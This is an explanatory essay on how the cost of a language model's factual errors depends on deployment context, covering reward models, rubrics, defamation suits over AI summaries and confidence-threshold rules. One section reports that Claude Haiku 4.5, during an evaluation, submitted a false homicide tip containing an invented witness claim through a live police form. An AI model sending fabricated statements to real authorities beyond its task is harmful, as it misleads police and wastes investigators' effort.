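# Why the cost of a factual error depends on how an answer is used, and what this means for reward models

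## How a language model's answers are scored

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people use them to look things up, draft reports and write text that goes straight onto a website. Some of what the models write is false, and developers try to reduce these errors by scoring a model's answers and training it to score higher. Most of these scores depend only on the question and the answer, so they don't reflect how serious an error would be.

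Suppose a man tries out a chatbot by asking for a hundred-word biography of his sister, who runs a hospital. Most of it is right, but one sentence says she lost an earlier job for falsifying accounts, which never happened. He laughs and closes the window. Now suppose a company with an online directory of local officials makes the same request, gets the same biography and posts it in her entry without checking it. A recruiter and a reporter read the page, and other sites copy it.

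The same error does very different amounts of harm in the two cases because the harm depends on the *deployment context*: the product the answer appears in, who reads it and for what purpose, and whether anyone checks it before acting on it. The harm therefore can't be worked out from the sentence alone. Publicity is only one factor. If the private reader were a board member deciding whether to renew the sister's contract, the error could harm her as much as it does on the web page.

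Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the usefulness of a response depends on its context, and that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. In their example, one can tell from the question which error is worse. The biography is a harder case because the man and the company may ask for it in exactly the same words.

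### What a factual error is

A factual error here means a false statement that a model presents as true. Researchers often call such errors hallucinations, which Kalai and colleagues describe as confident, plausible falsehoods. They are common in biographies. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI reports asking a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and getting three different answers, all wrong. The chatbot also got his birthday wrong three times. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own life story, which he chose because he knows it better than anyone.

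Pretraining is part of the reason models make factual errors. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This works well for things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, and for facts that appear often, such as the capital of France. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the rate of hallucination after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The details of a hospital administrator's career probably also follow no pattern and appear rarely.

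Later training reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which users had flagged factual mistakes by earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor. One of the two measures was whether a response contained any error, so a wrong graduation year and a false accusation of fraud would count the same.

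### Training from human feedback

Much of that later training developed from a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, and worked in three steps.

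1. Labelers wrote good answers to a set of prompts (a prompt is the text a user submits), and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, and training adjusts it so that the answer people preferred gets the higher number.
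3. The language model then answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm changed the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A penalty kept it from straying too far from the model of the first step.

The reward model stands in for the labelers, who would otherwise have had to read about 256,000 answers in the third step alone. How well it can do this depends on what the labelers knew. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they could also lack the information to check a claim. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised this second problem in a 2023 talk, The Decoder reported. A labeler comparing two biographies of an obscure administrator may well prefer the one with an invented scandal if it reads better.

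Even so, the method worked well enough that labelers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, the share of answers with made-up material fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. So a score that ignores how an answer will be used can still reduce errors overall, but it doesn't train the model to avoid errors more strongly where they would do more damage.

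The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer. This is *scoring in isolation*, though the isolation is incomplete because a prompt sometimes reveals how the answer will be used. The sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues print include a request for a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents and another for a summary that a second-grader could follow. A reward model can, at least in principle, take these uses into account. Other samples, which ask who built the Statue of Liberty or who Leonardo da Vinci is, don't reveal a use, and neither does the request for the sister's biography.

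Ouyang and colleagues say that their labelers also could not see the contexts in which a prompt or an answer would appear. This was partly because the team wanted to respect customers' consent and privacy. It took customer prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, rather than from customers' finished products, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. It also filtered personal information out of the training prompts. Telling labelers exactly where each answer would be used would have revealed a fair amount about the customer.

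The reward model also scores an answer before anyone uses it. In reinforcement learning, an episode is one run of the task from its start to its last reward. Each InstructGPT episode consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score. The posting, the recruiter and the copies on other sites, which made the directory's copy of the biography harmful, all come after the episode ends, so they can't change the score.

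### The harm label that the InstructGPT team dropped

Early in the project, the team tried to account for consequences by having labelers mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues explain that they dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would ultimately use the outputs. The Playground made this harder because its users were often experimenting, and many of their prompts perhaps had no settled use. The team gives the example of toxic text, which does harm when a chatbot sends it to a customer but may do some good when an engineer needs examples for training a toxicity filter.

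Ouyang and colleagues replaced the harm label with narrower questions, which they call proxies. Labelers marked whether an output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, whether it denigrated a protected class, and whether it contained sexual or violent content. Most of these questions can be answered from the text alone. The customer assistant question does involve a context, but that context is imagined and is the same for every answer. Labelers also gave yes-or-no labels for harmful advice and for hallucination. But the reward model was trained on the labelers' rankings, and they were instructed to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking.

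For the final evaluations the team reversed that order, and the written instructions for them show how far a labeler can get without knowing the use. They allow a labeler to accept slightly less truth for much more help, except in "high stakes" domains such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice. That is a real adjustment for the cost of an error, though it goes by subject matter, and biography is not among the subjects listed. Where two outputs are about equally helpful but are flawed in different ways, the labeler should rank lower the one more likely to harm the people most affected by the task. If the task leaves this unclear, the labeler should mark a tie. A bare request for a biography would often leave it unclear. (When training the reward model, the team dropped tied pairs, so a tie there taught it nothing.)

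One example in these instructions is very close to the sister's case. Under truthfulness, the instructions list that an output should not claim Hillary Clinton has served time in prison, with no condition about where the claim will appear. This works well enough for a famous person, because the labeler knows the claim is false and can mark it down for that reason alone. It helps less when the labeler has never heard of the person, or when both answers contain a falsehood and the labeler has to decide which is worse.

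Ouyang and colleagues caution that their labelers were not the users who wrote the prompts, so a labeler could misunderstand what a user meant. The same caution applies to all of this labeling. Labelers are likely to be even worse at guessing what the user will do with the answer.

### Scoring since 2022

Human feedback is now one part of a larger stage that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls post-training. Reward models have also become more general. Early ones served particular tasks, such as judging whether a summary was useful, but developers increasingly train a single model to measure "goodness" across many tasks, according to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026). This probably makes the missing context matter more. Someone who builds a scorer for news summaries already has a use in mind, and the people who rank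 its training examples can share it. A general-purpose scorer has no single intended use, and the standard input is still just a prompt followed by a response, according to *Reward Auditor* (2025).

For some tasks a computer can check the answer directly, for example by running tests on code or checking the solution to a mathematics problem (*RubricHub*, 2026). *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines this kind of reward as 1 when the output matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. Labelers then don't have to guess whether an answer is true, but a wrong load calculation gets the same 0 whether a student or a structural engineer asked for it.

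Most writing has no answer key, so developers have turned to rubrics to score it. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a set of explicit criteria that splits a judgement of quality into parts someone can check separately. The grader is usually another language model, known as a model judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system in which one model reads the prompt and writes the criteria, which might cover factual correctness or tone. A second model reads the prompt, two answers and the rubric, and predicts which answer people preferred.

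A rubric could take into account how an answer will be used, with a criterion such as "makes no unverified accusation, because this text will go online". Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that draw on legal statutes or financial guidelines, and others that try to capture expectations that users don't state. But a model that writes its criteria from the prompt has to guess the use, just as the labelers did, and common practice leaves little room for variation. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), rubric methods typically rely on one or a few calls to a model acting as a single "universal evaluator".

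Some researchers also give the scorer information about the user. Each test item in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) contains a question, a preferred and a rejected answer, and information drawn from the user's earlier questions. This might help a scorer tell a nurse from a novelist, but a scorer could not tell from the brother's past questions whether he was about to paste the biography into a public directory.

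Extra context can also make scores worse. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports an experiment in which three reward models scored one fixed answer to each of 127 questions alongside different psychological profiles of the user. The profiles accounted for 7 to 30% of the variation in scores. One model raised its scores for a distressed, vulnerable user, while the other two lowered theirs. The paper concludes that a scorer should judge quality independently of who the user is. The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that these three models handle profiles arbitrarily. It is weaker evidence against telling a scorer how an answer will be used, because the profiles described only the user's state of mind. Two people with identical profiles can use the same biography for very different purposes, and a scorer could treat all users alike while still penalizing an error more heavily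 in text meant for publication.

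## How a false statement turns into harm

The false sentence about the sister harms nobody until someone reads and believes it. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, calls the events between an AI system's deployment and the damage a "chain of harm". Hoffmann's framework, which drew on more than 200 incidents, counts a case as AI harm only if what the system did is directly linked to the damage.

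In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) distinguish between hazards, harms and risks. A swimming pool is a hazard, a drowning is a harm, and the risk is how likely the pool is to cause a drowning and how bad that would be. On these definitions, the false sentence is only a hazard. Derczynski and colleagues point out that some text, such as a graphic description of violence, can hurt whoever reads it, while a plausible false claim does harm only if someone presents it as true. For example, a novelist could use the sentence about falsified accounts, word for word, to describe an invented administrator without causing that harm.

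### From reading to loss

The number of people who read an answer depends almost entirely on where it goes. An answer in a chat window has one reader, while one on a directory page may have thousands, plus the readers of every site that copies it. The content has some influence, since people probably pass on a scandal more often than a wrong graduation year, but even a shocking claim spreads no further if its only reader closes the window without sharing it.

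The text of an answer strongly influences whether readers believe it. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, observe that ChatGPT's false statements read just like its true ones. A model that imitates human writing also imitates the details that make a report convincing, so an invented crime can come with invented quotations from reputable newspapers. An early version of ChatGPT produced the false claim that Lemley, a law professor, was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had written academic articles about trade secrets, and the paper suggests that the model made the connection from those. The articles would also make the claim more believable to anyone who knew his work slightly.

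Henderson and colleagues give three reasons why people may believe such claims: stories written in this style are usually true, ChatGPT gets many facts right, and people don't understand that it makes things up. The third reason has probably weakened since 2023 as chatbots have become familiar, but the second has probably become stronger, because a reader who rarely catches a chatbot in an error has less reason to suspect the next error.

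Belief also depends on who is reading. The brother laughs at the claim because he knows his sister's career. Haduong, Gao and Smith (2023), in *Risks and NLP Design*, asked eight crowdworkers and three people from culinary training programs to judge answers to questions about recipes. The crowdworkers gave the highest satisfaction rating to 94% of GPT-3's answers and 90% of answers written by people. The culinary experts gave it to 54% and 40%, so they were harder to please whoever had written the answer. The groups were very small, and a satisfied reader doesn't necessarily believe everything in an answer. Still, the result fits the common-sense view that a novice is more likely than an expert to accept the same text.

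People can catch a false statement at several points before it does harm. An editor can check a biography before posting it, and a recruiter can call the former employer before rejecting a candidate. The wording affects how easily readers can spot an error, and some proposed rewards depend on this. A claim that names a court and a year gives the reader something to look up, while an invented newspaper citation can make it seem that someone has already checked. But the wording doesn't determine whether anyone has the time or the duty to check. Hoffmann lists failures of human oversight separately from failures of the AI system, and argues that better testing can reduce the system's errors without fixing the weaknesses of the people who supervise it.

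The harm a false claim can do depends a good deal on its subject. Haduong and colleagues compare heart surgery, where a mistake can kill the patient, with laundry, where it can ruin a jacket. The harm also varies widely within cooking. When they had GPT-3 answer the same question ten times, its figures for the sesame seeds needed to make half a cup of tahini ranged from two tablespoons to a cup and a half. A cook who uses the wrong amount has to make more paste or has some left over. But a wrong answer about a substitute ingredient could send someone on a restricted diet to the hospital. The question is enough to tell these cases apart, but a request for the sister's biography doesn't show that the reader is about to vote on her contract.

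An error often harms someone other than the person who acts on it. Derczynski and colleagues list five groups that a model's output can harm: the companies that provide the model, developers, readers, publishers and the people whom the text describes. They consider the last group particularly vulnerable, because its members have no say in the process and may not know that the text exists. A cook who doesn't check a recipe usually eats the result, but when the directory company saves money by not checking the biography, most of the harm falls on the sister. A user's willingness to take risks is therefore a poor guide to how careful a model should be about third parties.

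Only some of these losses are reversible. The company can correct its page in a minute, but not the copies, and a recruiter who has already rejected the sister has no reason to read the page again. The sister also has to find out about the claim before she can ask anyone to remove it. The subject of the claim makes some difference here too, since people will readily accept a corrected birthday but may still suspect someone of fraud after that claim is corrected.

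### A worked example

A simple formula for the loss to readers multiplies four quantities:

expected loss to readers = number of readers × chance that a reader believes the claim × chance that a believer acts on it × loss to a reader who acts

The formula assumes the claim is false. It leaves out the loss to the person described, which needs its own line. The table applies the formula to the sister's biography. All the numbers are invented, and the units of loss are arbitrary. The private reader in the first column is a casual acquaintance, because the brother knows the claim is false.

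| | Private answer | Posted biography | Board member's private answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Chance that a reader believes it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a believer acts | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Loss to a reader who acts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss to readers | 5 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Expected loss to the sister | 21 | 6,000 | 8,001 |
| Total | 26 | 7,000 | 8,041 |

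The reader might be a recruiter, who loses by passing over the best candidate. Under the table's assumptions, the sister loses 2 units whenever someone believes the claim, even if that person does nothing, because one more person now thinks badly of her. She loses another 400 when an ordinary reader acts on it. For the posted biography, she loses 2,000 units from the 1,000 people who believe the claim and 4,000 from the ten who act on it. There is a 0.4 chance that the board member both believes the claim and acts on it, in which case she could lose the job, a loss of 20,000 units in the table.

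Posting the biography multiplies the number of readers by 2,000 but their total loss by only 200, because someone who asks for a biography is more likely to have a use for it than someone who comes across one on a web page. The board member's private chat causes a slightly larger total loss than the public page. Because the text is identical in all three columns, a developer deciding how sure a model should be before it answers would need the totals.

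The same calculation can include checks and corrections. If the directory company had an editor who caught nine out of ten such errors, the expected total for the posted biography would fall from 7,000 to 700. It would also fall to 700 if the company corrected the page after the first 200 readers, provided nobody had copied it.

The formula is crude in at least two ways. It treats readers as interchangeable, but an average 1% chance of acting could describe a thousand believers who each have a 1% chance, or ten recruiters who will certainly act and 990 people who have no reason to. It also treats readers as independent, but a reporter who believes the claim may publish it, which would raise the number of readers above 2,000. For a serious accusation, most of the expected loss may come from the small chance that someone like the reporter sees it.

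### Accusations that reached court

Court cases are useful here because they record how far a false statement got. But courts decide who is legally responsible for a statement, which isn't the same as how much harm it did.

*Walters v. OpenAI* concerned a summary of a lawsuit that ChatGPT wrote for a journalist, Fred Riehl. The summary falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. This accusation was about as serious as the one against the sister, but Riehl was its only reader, and he neither believed nor published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025.

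A similar accusation did much more damage to the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert after one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, wrongly described him as a sex offender. The First Nation later apologized, which repaired part of the damage to his reputation but didn't restore the concert. Although AI Overviews can have a huge audience, one organizer who believed the summary and could cancel the concert was enough to cause this loss. In its suit against Google, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric similarly says it lost customers after an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it.

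Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes another suit, by the author and television producer James Keene. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia as the source. According to his complaint, the Wikipedia article did not say this. A false citation like that would make readers more likely to believe the claim and less likely to check it. Keene also alleges that false statements kept appearing until at least late September 2026, long after he told Google about them. A search engine that generates summaries has no single page to correct, so removing an error may be harder than it is for the directory company. In September a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of the case to proceed, but Keene has not yet proved his claims.

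Keene is suing for libel *per se*, a category for accusations so serious that the law generally presumes damage. The plaintiff doesn't have to find readers who believed the statement and show what each of them did. The presumption skips most of the chain and relies on the subject of the accusation, which is in the text. This makes sense for a court, which deals with statements already published. It would work less well for scoring answers, because it would treat the brother's private chat and the directory page alike.

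Other courts have also let claims against Google go forward. In July 2026, Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI-generated statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Jacqueline So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reports that a Munich court found AI Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) describes that ruling, which Google is contesting, as making the company legally liable for the false claims. If such rulings stand, the company that publishes the text will bear some of the loss that now falls on the people described, and will have a stronger reason to check the text.

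Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, resembles the invented directory. The company's Grok model writes articles for public pages, so an error in a biography could reach many readers from the start. The harm still depends on what the error is about. A wrong graduation year may embarrass the publisher more than it hurts the person, even if 2,000 people read it.

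### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers have also put invented material into court documents themselves. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Henderson and colleagues cite, a federal court in New York sanctioned a lawyer who had cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer believed the false statement and acted on it by filing the brief. He suffered much of the loss himself because other people in court have both a duty and a motive to check what lawyers file.

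The invented citation would have done no damage if he had looked it up before filing. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) say that the harm from such filings required both the system's false output and the lawyer's failure to verify it. This is expected if the chances in the chain multiply, because reducing either one to zero prevents the loss.

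### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In the court cases, a person or a company presented the model's text to others, but in July 2026 a model did so itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's entry, which includes the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

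Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was probably producing example content for the task and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the text was suitable for an exercise, and the mistake was sending it through a live form. The same text would have reached no one if the test had used a copy of the page with no connection to the police.

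The false tip had very little effect. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police department didn't know about the tip until Anthropic got in touch. Staff then found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never gone to investigators, so they had no chance to believe it. The tip named no one, which also limited the harm it could have done, though a detective might have wasted days looking for a witness who did not exist. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with several other unintended actions and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

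That seems a fair description of the outcome, but Anthropic had not planned the spam mark as a safeguard. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that the company found the submission only on September 28, more than two months after the model sent it on July 18. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates the notification to police to October 7, while Anthropic's own report gives October 8. The department called the delay unacceptable and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". If the tip had gone to a detective in July, nobody at Anthropic would have known to withdraw it until the fall.

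### What 499 incidents add

Single cases can't show who is usually harmed by AI errors. Li and colleagues studied 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, which can produce images, audio and video as well as text. They took the reports from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, whose staff review submissions by hand, and kept only those in which a generative system was at fault.

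Two of the researchers recorded four things about each incident: the type of output, who suffered, what harm they suffered and what went wrong. They could enter up to two groups of victims, two harms and as many failures as applied. The pair practiced together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement by discussion. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had come to harm, they assumed the worst, so some entries reflect harm that an output could have caused. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

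Of the incidents, 301 (60%) involved a problem with how people used the system. Malicious use accounted for 198, undisclosed or unwelcome use for 80, and improper use for 23. Improper use means relying on AI for professional work without properly reviewing the output, as in the court filings. Hallucination contributed to 56 incidents (11%). These counts overlap because one incident could involve several failures.

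Most of the incidents harmed people who had not chosen to deal with the system. The largest category, which Li and colleagues call autonomy harms, consists mainly of impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. In 177 of its 178 cases, the victim was an outsider.

This is only weak evidence that false statements, too, mostly hurt people other than the user. Many of the outsiders in the study were victims of deepfakes made to deceive or humiliate, which is a different problem from an honest mistake in a biography. Among people and organizations that dealt directly with the system, hallucination was the failure most often associated with harm. This group includes the lawyer with the invented cases and companies whose own chatbots embarrassed them. The study also records 22 instances of defamation, but some may not have begun as errors, because its category of malicious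 use covers deliberate defamation.

An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, which Li and colleagues discuss, found the opposite for AI in general. In most of its 639 incident reports, the person harmed was the system's user. Li and colleagues see this difference as a sign that generative AI distributes harm differently from older systems. That is plausible, since older systems such as spam filters don't write about people. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their reports, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand, so some of the difference may come from the method.

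Both databases also miss a lot. Li and colleagues warn that sensational incidents, such as deepfakes of famous people, may be overreported. Hoffmann makes a similar point about the AI Incident Database, which depends on what journalists choose to cover. If a board member read a false claim in a private chat and quietly voted against the sister, she might never learn why, and no reporter would write about it. And few people would report a false biography that made someone laugh and close the window. Without a count of the harmless errors, nobody can use these incidents to estimate how often a false statement leads to a loss.

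## How the cost of an error decides when to answer

A developer can't keep the false sentence out of the sister's biography just by telling the model to state only true things, because the model can at best estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Someone has to decide how likely a claim must be before the model states it. That threshold depends on how much harm an error would do compared with how much a right answer would help.

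### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points. The model can also *abstain*, which means declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Abstaining earns 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than 0, that is, when p is greater than (1 − p) × L. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (1 + L) > L, so the model should answer when

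p > L / (1 + L)

L is the *error penalty*, and the fraction on the right is the *confidence threshold*, t. The table gives the threshold for four penalties, along with the expected score for stating a claim that is 80% likely to be true.

| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

With no penalty, even a wild guess is worth making. With a penalty of 9, the model should keep an 80% claim to itself. The formula also works in reverse, as L = t / (1 − t), so a developer who wants answers only above 90% confidence should charge 9 points for an error. (A 2025 preprint from OpenAI gives this formula but prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. The correct figure is 3, which Kalai and colleagues give in the version they published in *Nature* in 2026.)

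The penalty L is the loss from an error divided by the gain from a right answer. In the biography example's invented figures, the false sentence caused a loss of 26 units when an acquaintance read it privately and 7,000 when the company posted it. If a true sentence about the sister's career is worth 26 units to the acquaintance, L is 1 for the private answer. If it is worth about 370 units to all the directory's readers together, L is about 19 for the posted page.

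Publicity therefore raises the threshold only when it multiplies the harm of an error by more than it multiplies the benefit of a right answer. If posting a biography multiplied both by 2,000, the threshold wouldn't change. In the board member's private chat, where an error did 8,041 units of harm, L would be about 80 even if a right answer were worth 100 units, and the model would need almost 99% confidence to answer.

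A biography also contains many claims, so it matters whether the model applies the rule to each claim or to the whole text. If ten claims are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%. OpenAI's preprint counts a biography with any falsehood as an error, though it describes degrees of error as more natural. Under this all-or-nothing count, a model facing a penalty of 1 should refuse to write the biography, even though every claim easily clears the threshold. It makes more sense to apply the rule to each claim and leave out the doubtful ones.

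### Chow's rule

The threshold rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it, for example by passing an unclear handwritten letter to a person. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states Chow's rule for two classes: the system rejects an input whenever the probability of the more likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. A higher threshold means fewer errors but more rejections.

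Hellman and Raviv consider only thresholds of at least one half, because the more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least one half. Lower thresholds matter for questions with many possible answers. A model's best guess at a stranger's birthday may have a 5% chance of being right, and the model should still make the guess if a wrong answer does no harm.

Later work often states the rule in terms of costs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which a correct classification costs 0, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, and the system should reject when its top probability is 1 − c or less. This is the same rule on a different scale. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + L, so if the cost of an error is scaled to 1, c is 1 / (1 + L). When L is 3, c is 0.25 and the threshold is again 0.75.

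In this version, the cost c can vary from one input to another. This accounts for different uses only if the input shows how the answer will be used, which the request for the sister's biography doesn't.

Different errors can also have different costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits Chow with the cost-based approach and gives a more general form of it. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and declines to answer if that loss is greater than the cost of declining. The answer with the lowest expected loss need not be the most probable one. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to the claim that an administrator's employer dismissed her for fraud and 10% to the claim that she resigned. If a false report of dismissal costs 20 and a false report of resignation costs 1, the expected loss is 2 for reporting the dismissal and 0.9 for reporting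 the resignation. If the system had to report one, it would report the resignation, which is probably false. If it can leave the matter out at a cost of 0.5, it should do that.

A single penalty L leaves out these differences. OpenAI's preprint acknowledges this, calling its own division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". The simple rule is still a good guide for comparing the same claim in two settings, where the possible error is the same and only its cost changes.

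Chow's rule is still standard, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) treats it as an optimal form of rejection, but it is optimal only if the probabilities are right. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true, so about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports that this worked better on remote-sensing images.

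Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues point out in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that using one threshold for everything assumes confidence is equally reliable everywhere. A language model's confidence probably isn't, since its training data contains far more text about film stars than about hospital administrators. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in claims about administrators but is right only 70% of the time. If a correct claim scores 1 point and an error loses 3, the reported confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points per claim, but the model would actually lose 0.2.

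A developer who knew about this could set a stricter threshold for obscure people, but that would correct a mistake in p without accounting for the higher L on a public page. Varying the penalty also makes calibration more demanding. Hendrickx and colleagues note that with a threshold rule, confidence scores need only be consistent and fall on the correct side of the threshold. If a model faces a penalty of 1 in some settings and 19 in others, its scores have to fall on the correct side of two thresholds, 50% and 95%.

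### The same claim in two settings

Suppose a calibrated model is 90% sure that the sister lost an earlier job for falsifying accounts. In a private chat with a penalty of 1, stating the claim has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.8. On the directory page, with a penalty of 19, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 19, or −1.0. The model should state the claim in the chat and leave it off the page.

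How an answer is used matters only for claims whose probability of being true falls between the two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.95. A claim that is 99% likely to be true would score 0.98 on average in the chat and 0.80 on the page, so the model could state it in both. A claim that is 40% likely to be true should appear in neither. As models become more accurate, fewer of their claims may fall between the thresholds, but many claims about subjects like an obscure administrator's career still could.

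If the model has no information about how its answer will be used, it has to follow one rule for both uses. (It could also state the claim at random some of the time, but its average score would then lie between those of the two fixed rules.) The best rule depends on the share of requests that are private.

| Share of requests that are private | Always state the claim | Always withhold it | State it only in private |
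|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.62 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 50% | −0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |

When 90% of requests are private, the best single rule is to state the claim. The average score is then 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1.0, or 0.62, while a model told how each answer would be used would average 0.72. The 0.10 gap comes entirely from the posted answers. Out of 1,000 requests, the 900 private ones earn 720 points and the 100 posted ones lose 100. Telling the model about the use would avoid that loss and change nothing for the private users. A developer who looked only at the average would think the model was doing fairly well, and most users would have no reason to complain.

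When half the requests are private, stating the claim averages −0.10, so the best single rule is to withhold it, which scores 0. A model given the use of each answer would average 0.40. Here the whole loss falls on the private users, who each miss a claim worth 0.8 points in expectation.

A model that can't tell how its answer will be used should apply the average penalty to every request. If 90% of use is private, the average penalty is 2.8 and the confidence threshold is about 0.74, so the model should make a claim it is 90% sure of. If only half of use is private, the average is 10 and the threshold is about 0.91, so the model should withhold the same claim. In both cases, the average is too high for private chats and too low for public pages. A model that doesn't know the context can therefore be too bold or too cautious, and making it more cautious everywhere helps only if it was too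 bold to begin with.

The best single rule can also go out of date, because it switches from stating such claims to withholding them when the share of private requests falls below about 56%. If a developer chose to have the model state them when 90% of use was private, and companies then began posting the model's biographies until half of them were public, the average score would fall from 0.62 to −0.10 even though the model was no less accurate.

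### Why an unstated penalty leaves no best model

The same conflict appears when people compare models. According to OpenAI's preprint, if the threshold isn't stated, no single model will be best in general, except one that is always correct.

Suppose two models have the same knowledge and face the same 100 questions. The bold model answers all of them and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The cautious model skips the 30 it is least sure of and gets 68 right and 2 wrong. If each right answer earns 1 point and wrong answers carry no penalty, the bold model wins by 80 points to 68. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it loses by 60 to 66, and with a penalty of 9 it scores −100 against 50. The bold model got 12 of the 30 skipped questions right, or 40%, so the ranking changes when the confidence threshold for answering passes 0.4, which corresponds to a penalty of two thirds of a point.

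A model that was always right would score 100 whatever the penalty for errors, but OpenAI points out that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real-world questions are unanswerable.

A model that is told the penalty can answer all 100 questions when errors carry no penalty and skip 30 when each error loses 9 points, so it matches the better of the two models in both cases. Kalai and colleagues have since tested stated penalties.

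The preprint says the penalty might ideally reflect the likely real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It recommends stating a threshold even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary or random. This is reasonable for a test, where an arbitrary penalty can still show whether a model adjusts its answers to it. But someone deploying the model needs the penalty to be roughly right. If a directory company picked a penalty of 1 at random, its model would follow the instructions correctly and still post the claim about the sister.

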